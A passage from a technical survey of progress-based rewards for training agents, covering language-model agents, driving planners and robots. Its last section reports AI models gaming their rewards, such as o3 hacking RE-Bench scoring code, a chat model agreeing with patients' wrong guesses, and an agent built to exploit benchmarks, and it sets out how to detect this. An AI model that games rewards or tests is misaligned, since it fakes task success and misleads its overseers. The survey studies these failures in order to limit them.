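Hu and colleagues then trained the 27-billion-parameter model on all 1,170 tasks. They tested it on the same 18 tasks and on three versions of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. For versions 3.0 and 4.0, they used only tasks related to computing and mathematics.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Success per attempt, before and after | Solved in five attempts, before and after |
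|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 18 | 0.12, 0.16 | 0.17, 0.28 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 22 | 0.09, 0.14 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 18 | 0.04, 0.10 | 0.19, 0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 0.76, 0.79 | 0.86, 0.88 |

On Agents' Last Exam, the trained model solved five tasks at least once, up from three. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also solved five, but they did so in every attempt, while the trained model succeeded in only 16% of its attempts.

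Hu and colleagues designed their training tasks for this same benchmark. No training prompt shares eight consecutive words with any test task, but both sets plainly include some tasks of the same kind, such as cleaning up a retail data warehouse, cutting the cost of an Amazon cloud account and merging the pieces of a saved AI model. Practice on such tasks may have raised the mean score, although it doesn't directly explain the two additional solutions, which were in mathematics and science.

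Terminal-Bench was not a target, but versions 3.0 and 4.0 also include a task about merging a saved model. On version 3.0, the trained model solved one of the four machine-learning tasks and the untrained model solved none, but the category averages don't show which task it was. The two versions are not independent tests, because all 18 tasks in version 4.0 are among the 22 in version 3.0. On each, the gain in success per attempt is equivalent to solving about one more task. On version 2.1, the broadest test, the gain was three percentage points. All the results point in the same direction, so the training probably taught the model something general, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

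These comparisons with the untrained model also measure the combined effect of the new tasks and the progress reward. Separating the two effects would require training on the same tasks with only an outcome reward, as in the 9B experiment.

The same method raised the per-attempt success rate of a still larger model, GLM-5.3-Flash, from 0.29 to 0.37 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the share of tasks the model solved at least once stayed at 0.56. Hu and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. That is useful, but the main argument for a progress reward is that it helps with tasks an agent can't yet solve.

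### Models that judge each step

Most tasks don't come with a hidden solution, so a process reward model learns to score the intermediate steps of an attempt. An early example, Lightman and colleagues' *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used people's labels for individual steps in mathematical solutions. Labelling is expensive when an agent takes dozens of steps, so later methods estimate the labels from how often the agent succeeds when it continues from a given point. If 3 of 10 continuations succeed from before a step and 6 of 10 succeed from after it, the step has raised the estimated chance of success by 0.3. A model trained on many such estimates can score new steps without further continuations.

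Results with agents have been mixed. *SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tested a process reward model in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent gives text commands to complete chores. An agent trained with this model solved 73.9% of unseen tasks, the same percentage as an agent trained with the same algorithm on outcomes alone.

In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared rewards for agents that operate a phone from screenshots. They trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in AndroidWorld, which simulates a phone with working apps, and also tested them in MobileMiniWob++, which they had not used for training. The table shows success rates, including those for their proposed milestone reward.

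| Reward | AndroidWorld, 3B | MobileMiniWob++, 3B | AndroidWorld, 7B | MobileMiniWob++, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.1% | 52.1% | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome only | 26.7% | 55.6% | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Process reward | 27.5% | 54.3% | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Milestones | 31.0% | 57.6% | 44.0% | 61.1% |

The process reward beat the outcome-only reward in two of the four comparisons and lost in the other two. In both papers, the researchers used it as a baseline for their own method. Researchers have less reason to tune a baseline carefully, so these results are limited evidence against the approach.

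Zheng and colleagues argue that step scores can also reward actions that are carried out correctly but achieve nothing, such as opening a menu and closing it again. These scoring errors matter most in groups where every rollout fails and only the step scores count. Hu and colleagues cite Yu Wang's *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), in which agents collapsed when a reward poorly matched to the task similarly became the only one that counted.

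### Dividing final success among the steps

Wang and colleagues' own method, Stepwise Progress Attribution, starts from the final result and works out how much each step contributed. First, an agent that has learned from expert examples makes ten attempts at each training task. A second language model then learns to give each step a score *c*, so that the scores in a rollout add up to its final reward *R*:

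*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ ≈ *R*.

Suppose the agent has to serve a hot egg, and its attempts succeed only if it heats the egg before serving it. The model can match these results by giving all the credit to the heating step, but it can match them equally well by giving the credit to serving an egg that is already hot. The final rewards limit the possible scores without determining them, so a high score doesn't prove that a step caused the success.

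During training, the agent receives this progress score at each step, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the environment can execute its command. It solved 79.1% of ALFWorld's 134 unseen test tasks (106 tasks), compared with 73.9% (99 tasks) for the outcome-only agent. Removing either the progress scores or the bonus for valid commands lowered the result to 77.6% (104 tasks), only two fewer than the full method solved.

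To test whether the scores were informative, Wang and colleagues replaced them with random numbers in one experiment and divided the final reward equally among the steps in another. Neither variant did better than outcome-only training. Their agent solved 25% more of the tasks that took 25 to 29 steps than the outcome-only agent did, but it did worse on tasks that took fewer than five. This fits the purpose of the method, since connecting a final result to an early action is harder when many steps lie between them.

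In a longer training run, the bonus for valid commands could teach the agent to prolong attempts instead of completing the task. If rewards are not discounted, a success after ten valid commands earns about 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6, while a failure with 30 valid commands earns about 0 + 30 × 0.5 = 15. The success rate improved anyway, perhaps because the agent had already learned from expert examples and rarely issued that many commands. Replacing the bonus with a small penalty for invalid commands would discourage them without rewarding longer attempts.

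### Milestones from successful attempts

ADMIRE, a milestone method that Zheng and colleagues tested on phone agents, also learns from the agent's attempts. When the agent completes a task, a language model turns the attempt into an ordered list of key steps, such as clicking the search button. If the agent later finds a better route, the model revises the list, so the milestones aren't tied to a route that a designer chose beforehand.

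During training, a smaller model compares a description of each action with the next milestone on the list. If the two are similar enough, the agent earns a reward and moves on to the following milestone. In successful attempts, only matching steps earn this extra reward, so that the reward doesn't reinforce detours. In failed attempts, every step earns a reward equal to the share of milestones reached, and matching steps earn a further bonus. The weight of all these rewards declines during training.

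Wrong steps in a failed attempt can therefore earn reward. Suppose an agent reaches four of the five milestones for adding a contact and then deletes the contact. Every step earns 0.8 before weighting, including the deletion. Matching descriptions of actions to milestones is also less reliable than checking the phone's state. If the agent taps "Save" and the app doesn't respond, the description may still match the milestone.

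The milestone reward gave the best result in all four columns of the table. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, the 7B model completed five more tasks when trained with milestones than when trained with the outcome-only reward. On the hardest tasks, the success rates were 19.0% with milestones, 9.5% with the outcome-only reward and 14.3% without training. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that milestones are especially helpful on long tasks, but the percentages correspond to four, two and three tasks out of 21.

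A more basic limitation is that ADMIRE has no milestones for a task until the agent has completed it once. It can speed up learning on tasks the agent occasionally solves, but failures on a task the agent has never solved earn no milestone reward. TEV can score those failures from the start using its hidden solutions.

### Step scores from the trained policy

Another possible source of step rewards is the policy itself. Suppose a designer trains an agent for final success and penalizes departures from its initial policy, with a penalty of strength β. For the best policy under this objective,

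β × log(π(*a*|*s*) / π₀(*a*|*s*)) = *A*(*s*, *a*).

Here π₀(*a*|*s*) is the initial policy's probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and π(*a*|*s*) is the probability after training. The advantage, *A*, measures how much the action improves the agent's prospects from that situation, after accounting for the penalty.

For example, if β is 0.5 and training raises the probability of reading a file before editing it from 0.1 to 0.4, that step scores 0.5 × log 4 = 0.69. A step whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 scores −0.35. The designer gets a score for every step without collecting labels or training a separate judge.

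The equation is exact only for the best policy, and real training usually stops before reaching it. The scores also can't reflect anything that the first round of training failed to learn. If every rollout fails, the policy doesn't change and every step scores zero. The approach is therefore better suited to passing on what one training run has learned than to getting an agent started on a task it never solves.

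### Bonuses that depend on success

A designer can also make extra rewards conditional on final success. For instance, an agent that answers questions could earn a bonus for well-chosen searches only when its final answer is right. It then has no reason to search just to collect the bonus. But the bonus can't help distinguish between failed attempts, since none of them receive it.

Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, tested conditional bonuses on a 4-billion-parameter agent for computer-security tasks. One bonus rewarded successful attempts that took fewer rounds, where a round is one call to the model and any tool use that follows, and another rewarded those that took less computing time. After learning from a stronger model's solutions, the agent succeeded within 20 rounds in 76% of attempts at tasks held out of training. The researchers then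 trained four versions of the agent, each with a different reward, and ran each version 100 times.

| Reward | Success within 5 rounds, best version | Success within 20 rounds, best version | Success within 20 rounds, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| With bonus for fewer rounds | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| With bonus for less time | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| With both bonuses | 63% | 87% | 79% |

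Outcome-only reward worked well because the agent already succeeded often. If the agent succeeded 76% of the time on every task, a group of eight rollouts would almost always contain at least one success. By contrast, the 27B model in TEV started with a success rate of 3.2% on its training tasks. At that average rate, at least 46% of groups would contain no success, even with the 24 rollouts per task that Hu and colleagues used.

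The best results within 20 rounds differ by at most three attempts out of 100. Normann and colleagues used the same held-out tasks to choose the best version from each training run, so the figures are probably somewhat too high. The bonus for fewer rounds made the agent faster, raising success within five rounds from 50% to 80%. With further training, however, success within 20 rounds fell to 75%, lower than with the outcome-only reward. Normann and colleagues suspect the agent learned to try familiar methods before checking whether they suited the current system.

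Both bonuses reward efficiency, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewarding partial progress would have helped. Normann and colleagues did not try this because they had no reliable way to verify intermediate progress across different kinds of security task.

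## Robots and vehicles trained on measures of progress

In a Gran Turismo time trial, distance along the track measures nearly everything the designer wants. On a public road, a car also has to avoid other people, stay on the road and drive smoothly enough not to jolt its passengers. Driving researchers therefore combine progress and safety in a single score. They published such scores as tests, and several groups now train on them.

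### A driving score that includes progress

*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2024) is a benchmark built from recordings of real traffic. The driving policy, which researchers call a planner, receives camera images and other sensor data, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It returns a plan for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along that plan while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The planner gets no new images during those four seconds, so it can't correct a mistake.

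The score for each scene, called the PDM score, is

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

- NC stands for "no at-fault collision". It is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC, drivable area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- EP, ego progress, is the distance the car advances along its route, divided by an estimate of how far it could safely have gone. The estimate comes from a rule-based planner that knows the whole scene, and the ratio can't exceed 1.
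- TTC, time to collision, is 0 if the car is ever so close to another road user that it would soon hit them at its current speed and heading. Otherwise it is 1.
- C, comfort, depends on how hard and how abruptly the car accelerates or brakes.

Suppose the rule-based planner could have advanced 30 metres and the car advances 24, smoothly and at a safe distance from everyone. EP is 24/30 = 0.8, and the score is (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.92. If the car follows another vehicle too closely, the score falls to 6/12 = 0.50. If it hits a cyclist, the score is 0 regardless of how far it advanced.

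A car that stands still for four seconds makes no progress but can still earn full marks for safety and comfort, which gives it a score of 7/12, or about 0.58. An idle agent should normally score zero on a metric used as a reward.

Researchers average the score over about 12,000 test scenes and multiply it by 100. A car that keeps its speed and direction scores 20.6, and a network that receives the speed, acceleration and instruction but no images scores 65.6. The camera-based planners that Dauner and colleagues tested scored about 84. These gaps exist partly because Dauner's team removed the easy scenes. On the unfiltered recordings, a car that kept its speed and direction scored 79, and human drivers scored only 91.

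On the filtered test, human drivers scored 94.8. They had no collisions, never left the road and always kept a safe distance, so almost their entire shortfall comes from progress, where they averaged 87.5%. Applying the scoring formula to these averages reproduces the human score only because nobody incurred a penalty, and *S2Planner* (2026) cautions against applying it to averaged components in general. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports a camera-based planner that scored 95.5. A planner can beat the human score only by getting further in four seconds than people chose to, which isn't necessarily better driving.

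### Planners trained on the score

In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a planner called ZTRS on an extended version of the score, which also covers traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. The planner chooses from a fixed list of 16,384 four-second plans, which the researchers made by grouping recorded drives. Because the other road users don't react, a program can score every plan in every training scene in advance. Training then raises the probability of plans that score above the scene's average and lowers the probability of the rest. Scoring every plan avoids the usual problem that an untrained agent rarely finds a good action by chance.

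The researchers tested ZTRS on Navhard, a set of difficult scenes that includes artificially generated views of what could happen next. It scored 3.8 points higher than a strong baseline with one image network and 2.8 points higher with another. On the ordinary test scenes, it only matched planners that had learned from human driving. All of these tests use the training measure, so they can't reveal a flaw in it.

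Li and colleagues also tested ZTRS in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, where the planner repeatedly receives new images that reflect its earlier actions, so small errors can build up. They report the best result to date and conclude that ZTRS is not merely hacking its reward. That conclusion is fair as far as compounding errors are concerned. But HUGSIM's score multiplies route completion by checks for collisions, road departures, safety margins and comfort, most of which were also part of the reward. Bad driving that none of these checks detects would go unnoticed in both training and evaluation.

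*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined the PDM score with imitation. Its planner first learns to prefer plans that resemble the human driver's and have a high PDM score. It then trains on pairs of plans, one good and one that looks human but scores badly. This second stage addresses a weakness of pure imitation, which penalizes braking slightly earlier than the human driver as much as braking slightly later, although only braking later risks hitting the car in front. DriveDPO scored 90.0, 1.9 points above the best imitation-based planner.

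This gain is hard to find in closed-loop driving. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes. Bench2Drive's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, and a route counts as a success only if the car finishes it without an infraction. The table shows six of the planners, with DriveDPO's PDM score taken from Shang and colleagues.

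| Planner | PDM score | Closed-loop driving score | Closed-loop success |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 | 31% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 | 50% |
| DriveDPO | 90.0 | 62.0 | 31% |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 | 42% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 | 60% |

DriveDPO beats WoTE by 1.7 points on the PDM score but does no better in closed-loop tests, where Hydra-NeXt beats both by a wide margin. The comparison is rough because the versions of a planner that ran on the two benchmarks may differ in their networks or training data, and because a single planner's closed-loop score varies by about five points between runs.

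Across the eight planners with complete data, the PDM score and the closed-loop score had a rank correlation of 0.90, so the PDM score is a useful guide to which planners drive well. Of its components, progress correlated most with the closed-loop score (0.83). Collisions correlated least (0.45), probably because nearly all these planners avoid collisions in more than 98% of scenes.

SafeDrive is the main exception. It has the best safety results of the eight and the third-highest PDM score, but ranks only fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution. A car that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses little on NAVSIM, but over a whole route it may miss a green light and run out of time. This explanation is plausible, but their data don't support it well for SafeDrive, which made more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, both of which beat it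 in closed-loop driving. The closed-loop figures also come from a version of Bench2Drive that reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score.

Small gains on the PDM score need similar care. *CARE-Drive* (2026) tests an extra progress reward that the planner earns only when it drives safely. The reward raised the score from 88.74 to 88.84, but doubling its weight brought the score slightly below 88.74. When Dauner and colleagues trained one planner three times with different random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.56, more than five times the 0.10 gain.

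### How many crashes a reward accepts

Any reward function that rewards progress and penalizes collisions implies how much progress makes up for a crash. Knox, Allievi and colleagues calculated this amount in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information for the calculation.

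The first comparison is between a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher reward.

Their next test adds a third drive, in which the car arrives safely. If the car arrives with probability *p* and otherwise crashes halfway, driving and staying parked are equally good when

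*p* × *G*(arrives) + (1 − *p*) × *G*(crashes) = *G*(parked),

where *G* is the return. Solving for *p* gives the risk that the reward function accepts, which Knox and colleagues convert into kilometres per collision.

The result is especially simple if the car earns *r* points per kilometre, loses *P* points in a crash and earns nothing while parked:

accepted kilometres per collision = *P* / *r*.

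If a car earns one point per kilometre and loses 100 points per crash, driving is worthwhile as long as it crashes less than once every 100 kilometres. That penalty may look severe to a designer whose simulated trips are a few hundred metres long. For driving to be worthwhile only when the car crashes less than once every 500,000 kilometres, the penalty would have to be 500,000 points.

Even the strictest of the nine reward functions allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues estimated for legally drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. The estimate is rough, but it could be off by a large factor and the comparison would still hold. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, where road safety isn't relevant.

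The same test applies to the PDM score. Suppose a planner at a crossing can't tell whether a dark shape is a shadow or a pedestrian. Waiting earns 0.58. Driving on earns 1 if the shape is a shadow and 0 if it is a pedestrian, so it has the higher expected score unless the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 5/12, or 42%. Slowing down enough to be safe while covering 0.8 of the possible distance would earn 0.92, but driving on still has the higher expected score if the chance is below 8%. The planner would be taking these risks in a single four-second scene. The safety-margin part of the score doesn't discourage them, because if the road is empty, the car has kept its distance from everyone.

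Multiplying by zero takes away at most the planner's score for one scene, so it is a milder penalty than it looks. This may be acceptable in a benchmark that ranks planners, since researchers can read the collision figures separately. A designer who uses the score as a reward should consider subtracting a much larger penalty for collisions.

One practical argument for lenient penalties is that a half-trained agent crashes often, so if each crash is penalized heavily, its best option is not to drive. *DriveMind* (2025) describes this outcome for two baselines whose reward was −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. They gained nothing by moving, so they had little incentive to drive, and one settled at a speed close to zero. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the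 agent improves, so that the final reward still reflects the risk people would accept.

Their review also found that 13 of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. An agent that loses points for changing lanes has a reason to stay in its lane even when a pedestrian beside it behaves unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely were among these 13, and none of the eight separated these rewards from the real objective or discussed whether the rewards changed which policy was best.

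All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards said they trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. Knox and colleagues suspect this is why they saw no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers. But a reward tuned this way may suit only the learning algorithm, the training time and the roads the designers used.

### Estimating progress from video

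Developers can measure a car's progress along its route on a map, but a robot that opens a door or assembles furniture has no route. In simulation, a program can measure progress by looking up the door's angle. A physical robot often has only camera images, so developers have to build a model that estimates progress from them.

As in NetHack, the model can learn this from recordings of experts. Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Then-Act*, use such recordings in two stages. They begin by teaching a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, to put frames in order:

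1. They take a short clip of an expert, keep its first frame in place and shuffle the others.
2. The model describes each shuffled frame and gives it a rank, with higher ranks for later stages of the task.
3. The model earns a reward equal to the rank correlation between its order and the true one.

Shuffling stops the model from giving higher ranks to frames just because it receives them later. The fixed first frame shows the model where the clip began. Without it, a shuffled clip of a door opening might look the same as one of a door closing.

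The researchers then freeze the model and use it to train an agent. Every 15 steps, the model receives the agent's latest frames in shuffled order and ranks them. The agent's reward is the correlation between these ranks and the frames' true order, averaged over two shuffles. If the model swaps the middle two of four frames, for example, the correlation is 0.8. An agent that steadily opens a door produces frames that are easy to order, while one that waves its arm about produces frames with no clear order and earns roughly zero.

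This reward measures whether the agent is advancing, not how far it has got, so an agent that opens the door halfway in 15 steps can receive the same reward as one that opens it completely. If finishing ends the rollout, a slow agent could receive more in total, since a rollout of 60 steps includes four rewards and one of 30 steps only two. Maksyuta and colleagues do not report such stalling, but a designer should compare the length of successful rollouts before and after training to check for this.

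They tested the method on two Game Boy games, the puzzle game *Catrap* and the action game *Kirby*, and on simulated robot tasks. The table gives the success rates in the games, averaged over five training runs. In the first row, the agent was rewarded only for finishing the level.

| Reward | *Catrap* level 2 | *Catrap* level 4 | *Catrap* level 6 | *Kirby* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
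| Frame order, model without this training | 47% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Frame order, trained model | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |

The learned reward worked better than rewarding success itself on the puzzle levels, as one would expect if an untrained agent rarely finishes them. It did much worse on *Kirby*.

In simulated robot tasks such as opening a drawer and hammering, the method outperformed Rank2Reward, an earlier approach that needs a separate model for each task. But it did worse than methods that also reward the agent for resembling the expert. Maksyuta and colleagues think this is because the model sometimes gives high scores to movements that look plausible but don't accomplish the task.

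### Grading rollouts with the same model

A model that orders frames can also grade a finished rollout, with mixed results in four examples. A well-trained model sensibly gave 0.77 to a *Catrap* rollout in which the character moved towards the end of the level, and −0.04 to one in which it went back and forth. But models trained on a different level gave 0.66 to a rollout that ended in a dead end and only 0.15 to a *Kirby* rollout with clear progress. The second model had not learned to ignore the moving background in *Kirby*.

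These last two grades are in the wrong order, and an evaluator who sees only the numbers cannot tell. A model that is accurate on familiar scenes can still make this kind of error. A model trained on *Catrap*'s first level ordered frames from that level with a correlation of 0.90, but its correlation on the third level was −0.12. Training on all eight levels raised the third-level correlation to 0.64.

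A high grade also doesn't mean that the task is complete. The frames of a recording that stops when the door is half open may be easy to put in order. In one experiment, Maksyuta and colleagues ended each rollout after 15 steps, which were too few to finish the level. The reward rose steadily during training, but the success rate did not. The agent began to succeed only after they let new rollouts start where the best previous ones had ended.

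The reward also depends on how much video the model sees at once. The researchers tested this with a video of a robot opening a door, played forwards and backwards several times. When the model scored one second at a time, the total reward kept rising through the repetitions, although the door was getting no closer to staying open. Windows of three to five seconds largely removed the problem, and longer ones gave almost no signal until the final opening. Shortening the window to give more frequent feedback may therefore bring back the reward for repeatedly doing and undoing the same action.

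These errors are especially problematic when the same model provides both the training reward and the evaluation score, because the evaluation then counts the same dead ends as progress. Comparing scores with final success therefore requires rollouts from the scenes where the robot will work, and a person or a sensor must judge success.

### What changes outside simulation

The experiments with Rank-Then-Act all took place in games and simulators, so they don't show how well the method works on a physical robot. The simulated boat in CoastRunners could catch fire thousands of times without any real damage, but a physical arm that explores by trial and error can break itself or the things around it, and a car can kill someone. Shang and colleagues mention an earlier system that learned to follow a lane in a real car, using a single camera and a reward based on distance. According to Li and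 colleagues, early attempts at real-world training ran into problems with safety and efficiency. NAVSIM avoids these problems by training and testing on recordings, but other road users in the recordings can't respond to what the car does.

Scoring is also harder for a kitchen robot than for a vehicle. The PDM score relies on maps and on the labelled position of every road user in the recording. But a kitchen robot has to infer from its cameras whether the cup is upright, and if its own arm blocks the view, both the policy and the progress model may get this wrong. The evaluator can check the result independently with an extra camera that the policy doesn't use, or with a sensor in the door.

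Physical trials are slow as well. Each simulated robot task took a million training steps. At ten steps a second, a physical robot would need about 28 hours of uninterrupted movement, plus time for someone to close the door after each attempt. Slow trials also limit evaluation. If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, its true success rate could plausibly lie between 48% and 85%, so 20 trials can't confirm a modest improvement. Measuring rare accidents requires far more data. A car would have to drive 1.5 million kilometres without a collision before an evaluator could be 95% confident that it has fewer than one per 500,000 kilometres.

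People who step in to prevent damage also affect the measurement. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how often the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that a cautious safety driver prevents collisions but makes this figure look worse, while a relaxed one makes it look better but allows more collisions. They recommend reading it together with the distance driven per collision, since either figure alone can improve without any change in the car's driving.

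## How agents game progress rewards, and how to detect and limit it

The boat that circled a lagoon in CoastRunners and the Pokémon agents that kept healing their creature both earned high rewards without completing their tasks. Their designers could have spotted this in the training logs, which record the scores, lengths and outcomes of rollouts. The signs to look for depend on which weakness the agent exploits.

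### What agents exploit, and how it shows

Both of these agents collected the same reward repeatedly. This behavior shows up as a rising number of rewards from a single source within one rollout, often along with longer rollouts. It doesn't show up in the total, since ten rewards for one buoy add up to as much as one reward for each of ten buoys, so the designer has to log every part of the reward separately.

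Other agents settle for partial credit because finishing the task is harder. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a medical chat task that made this possible. A model earned 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient's guess. Agreeing with the patient takes no medical knowledge, and the trained model learned to do it even when the patient was wrong. When an agent settles for partial credit, progress rises during training while final success stays flat.

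Even with a good progress reward, an agent's progress score on a hard task can rise for a while without any successes, because the agent gets closer to finishing before it finishes for the first time. The scores at which rollouts end help to distinguish this from gaming. If more and more rollouts end at the same score, just short of the hard step, the agent has probably given up on that step. If training is working, the agent eventually starts to succeed. The Accio Team's *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) reports that training raised the partial credit of Occamy-1.0, a model for office tasks, from 39.4 to 69.1 on a test of workflow automation, and its strict pass rate from 7.5% to 27.6%. The remaining gap of about 40 points is not by itself evidence of gaming.

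A learned scorer has errors that its designer may not know about. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recounts how OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality. It happened to give higher scores to texts that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT then kept bringing them up. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* ("Anthropic halted the training of its new AI for a simple reason"), an Anthropic model rewarded for honesty learned that caveats raised its score and used them excessively. The sign of such an error is a habit that becomes more common in the rollouts although no task calls for it.

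Agents that gain access to the scoring code or the answers are harder to catch, because the recorded success rate rises along with measured progress. The sign is a score that can't be explained by the agent's work, such as full marks after a few steps, a sudden jump between two rounds of training, or a result better than the best known solution. The Accio Team screens its rollouts for unusually high reward after little work.

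### Why almost every progress reward can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can rule out such failures altogether. They compare a proxy reward with the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

*J*(proxy, π) > *J*(proxy, π′) and *J*(true, π) < *J*(true, π′),

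where *J* is the expected return. In other words, switching from π′ to π improves the proxy and makes the real result worse.

Their main theorem covers the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities. Over this set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in two trivial cases: one reward is constant and gives every policy the same value, or both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

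A delivery robot that can earn credit for two outcomes shows why. It can deliver the parcel or stop at the customer's gate, and if it does neither, it stays in the depot and earns nothing. The designer values only deliveries, at 1 each, but the proxy also gives a small credit *c* for reaching the gate. If a policy delivers with probability *a* and stops at the gate with probability *b*, then

true reward = *a*,

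proxy reward = *a* + *c* × *b*.

Let *c* be 0.01. A policy that delivers in 0.5% of rollouts and otherwise stays in the depot has a proxy reward of 0.005. A policy that always stops at the gate has a proxy reward of 0.01 and never delivers anything, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. However small a positive *c* is, a policy that always stops at the gate ranks above one that delivers with a probability below *c* and otherwise stays in the depot. A penalty for stopping at the gate causes the same kind of conflict in reverse. The conflict disappears only when *c* is zero, which makes the two rewards identical.

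Delivering every time is still the best policy under both rewards. The theorem concerns the imperfect policies that training passes through and may get stuck in.

Potential-based shaping meets the theorem's condition because it preserves the ranking of policies. Keeping the final progress, as TEV does, violates that condition. For a reward that does this, Hu and colleagues' limit on how much success an agent can give up for progress is more useful than the theorem, which shows only that some such trade exists.

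The theorem also depends on the policies being free to mix outcomes in any proportion. Suppose the robot has only three policies: deliver every time, stop at the gate every time, or stay in the depot every time. The proxy ranks them in that order, while the true reward ranks delivering first and ties the other two. No pair is reversed, so the proxy is safe for these three policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set containing at least two policies that behave differently has a proxy that is safe without being trivial.

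The designer still has to find that proxy, and intuition is unreliable. In one of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it only for the attic and bedroom is safe, but rewarding it only for the attic is not, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms.

The theorem still applies if a designer considers only the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic. Most neural-network policies keep some randomness during training, so a designer can't expect the exception for finite sets to cover the training run. The exception can cover a choice among ten finished policies, or a comparison of one policy before and after training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) derives a guarantee for a set of two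 policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition of reward hacking must first settle what counts as a reasonable proxy. If a reward never had much to do with the goal, a bad result from optimising it is hardly hacking. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward as a problem even if no training run would find it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

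A hackable reward also doesn't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents trained on imperfect, hand-written proxies hacked them in five of nine settings. A designer therefore can't use the theorem to estimate how likely hacking is in a particular run.

### How often agents do it

In April 2026, a team at Berkeley tested how easily eight agent benchmarks could be gamed. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's agent scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld, without solving any tasks. The team built the agent to exploit the benchmarks, so these results don't show how often ordinary agents do so. The results matter most to designers who want to use such a benchmark as a reward.

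In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in ordinary test runs OpenAI's o3 hacked the scoring 0.7% of the time on HCAST, a large set of tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it did so in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. On one RE-Bench task, every run eventually included a hack.

In the RE-Bench tasks, the model could see the entire scoring function. METR thinks this may have suggested the idea of bypassing the function and made it easier to do. But METR also notes that these tasks may be harder and that the agent ran with different supporting software, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from seeing the scoring function.

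Asking the model to behave made little difference. METR added one of four instructions to a task, such as a request not to cheat, and ran each version 20 times. In the results, which Rogero reprints, the model planned a hack in 70% to 95% of runs with an added instruction and 80% of runs without one. Each run accounts for five percentage points, so these differences mean little.

The Accio Team found far fewer cases when it audited 4,352 rollouts for Occamy-1.0. The audit had three stages:

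1. Programs searched for suspicious actions and unusual combinations of reward and effort.
2. Reviewers judged each rollout in the context of its task, and every suspicious case got an independent second review.
3. The team compared the most serious cases with the raw record of the agent's actions and the evaluator's evidence.

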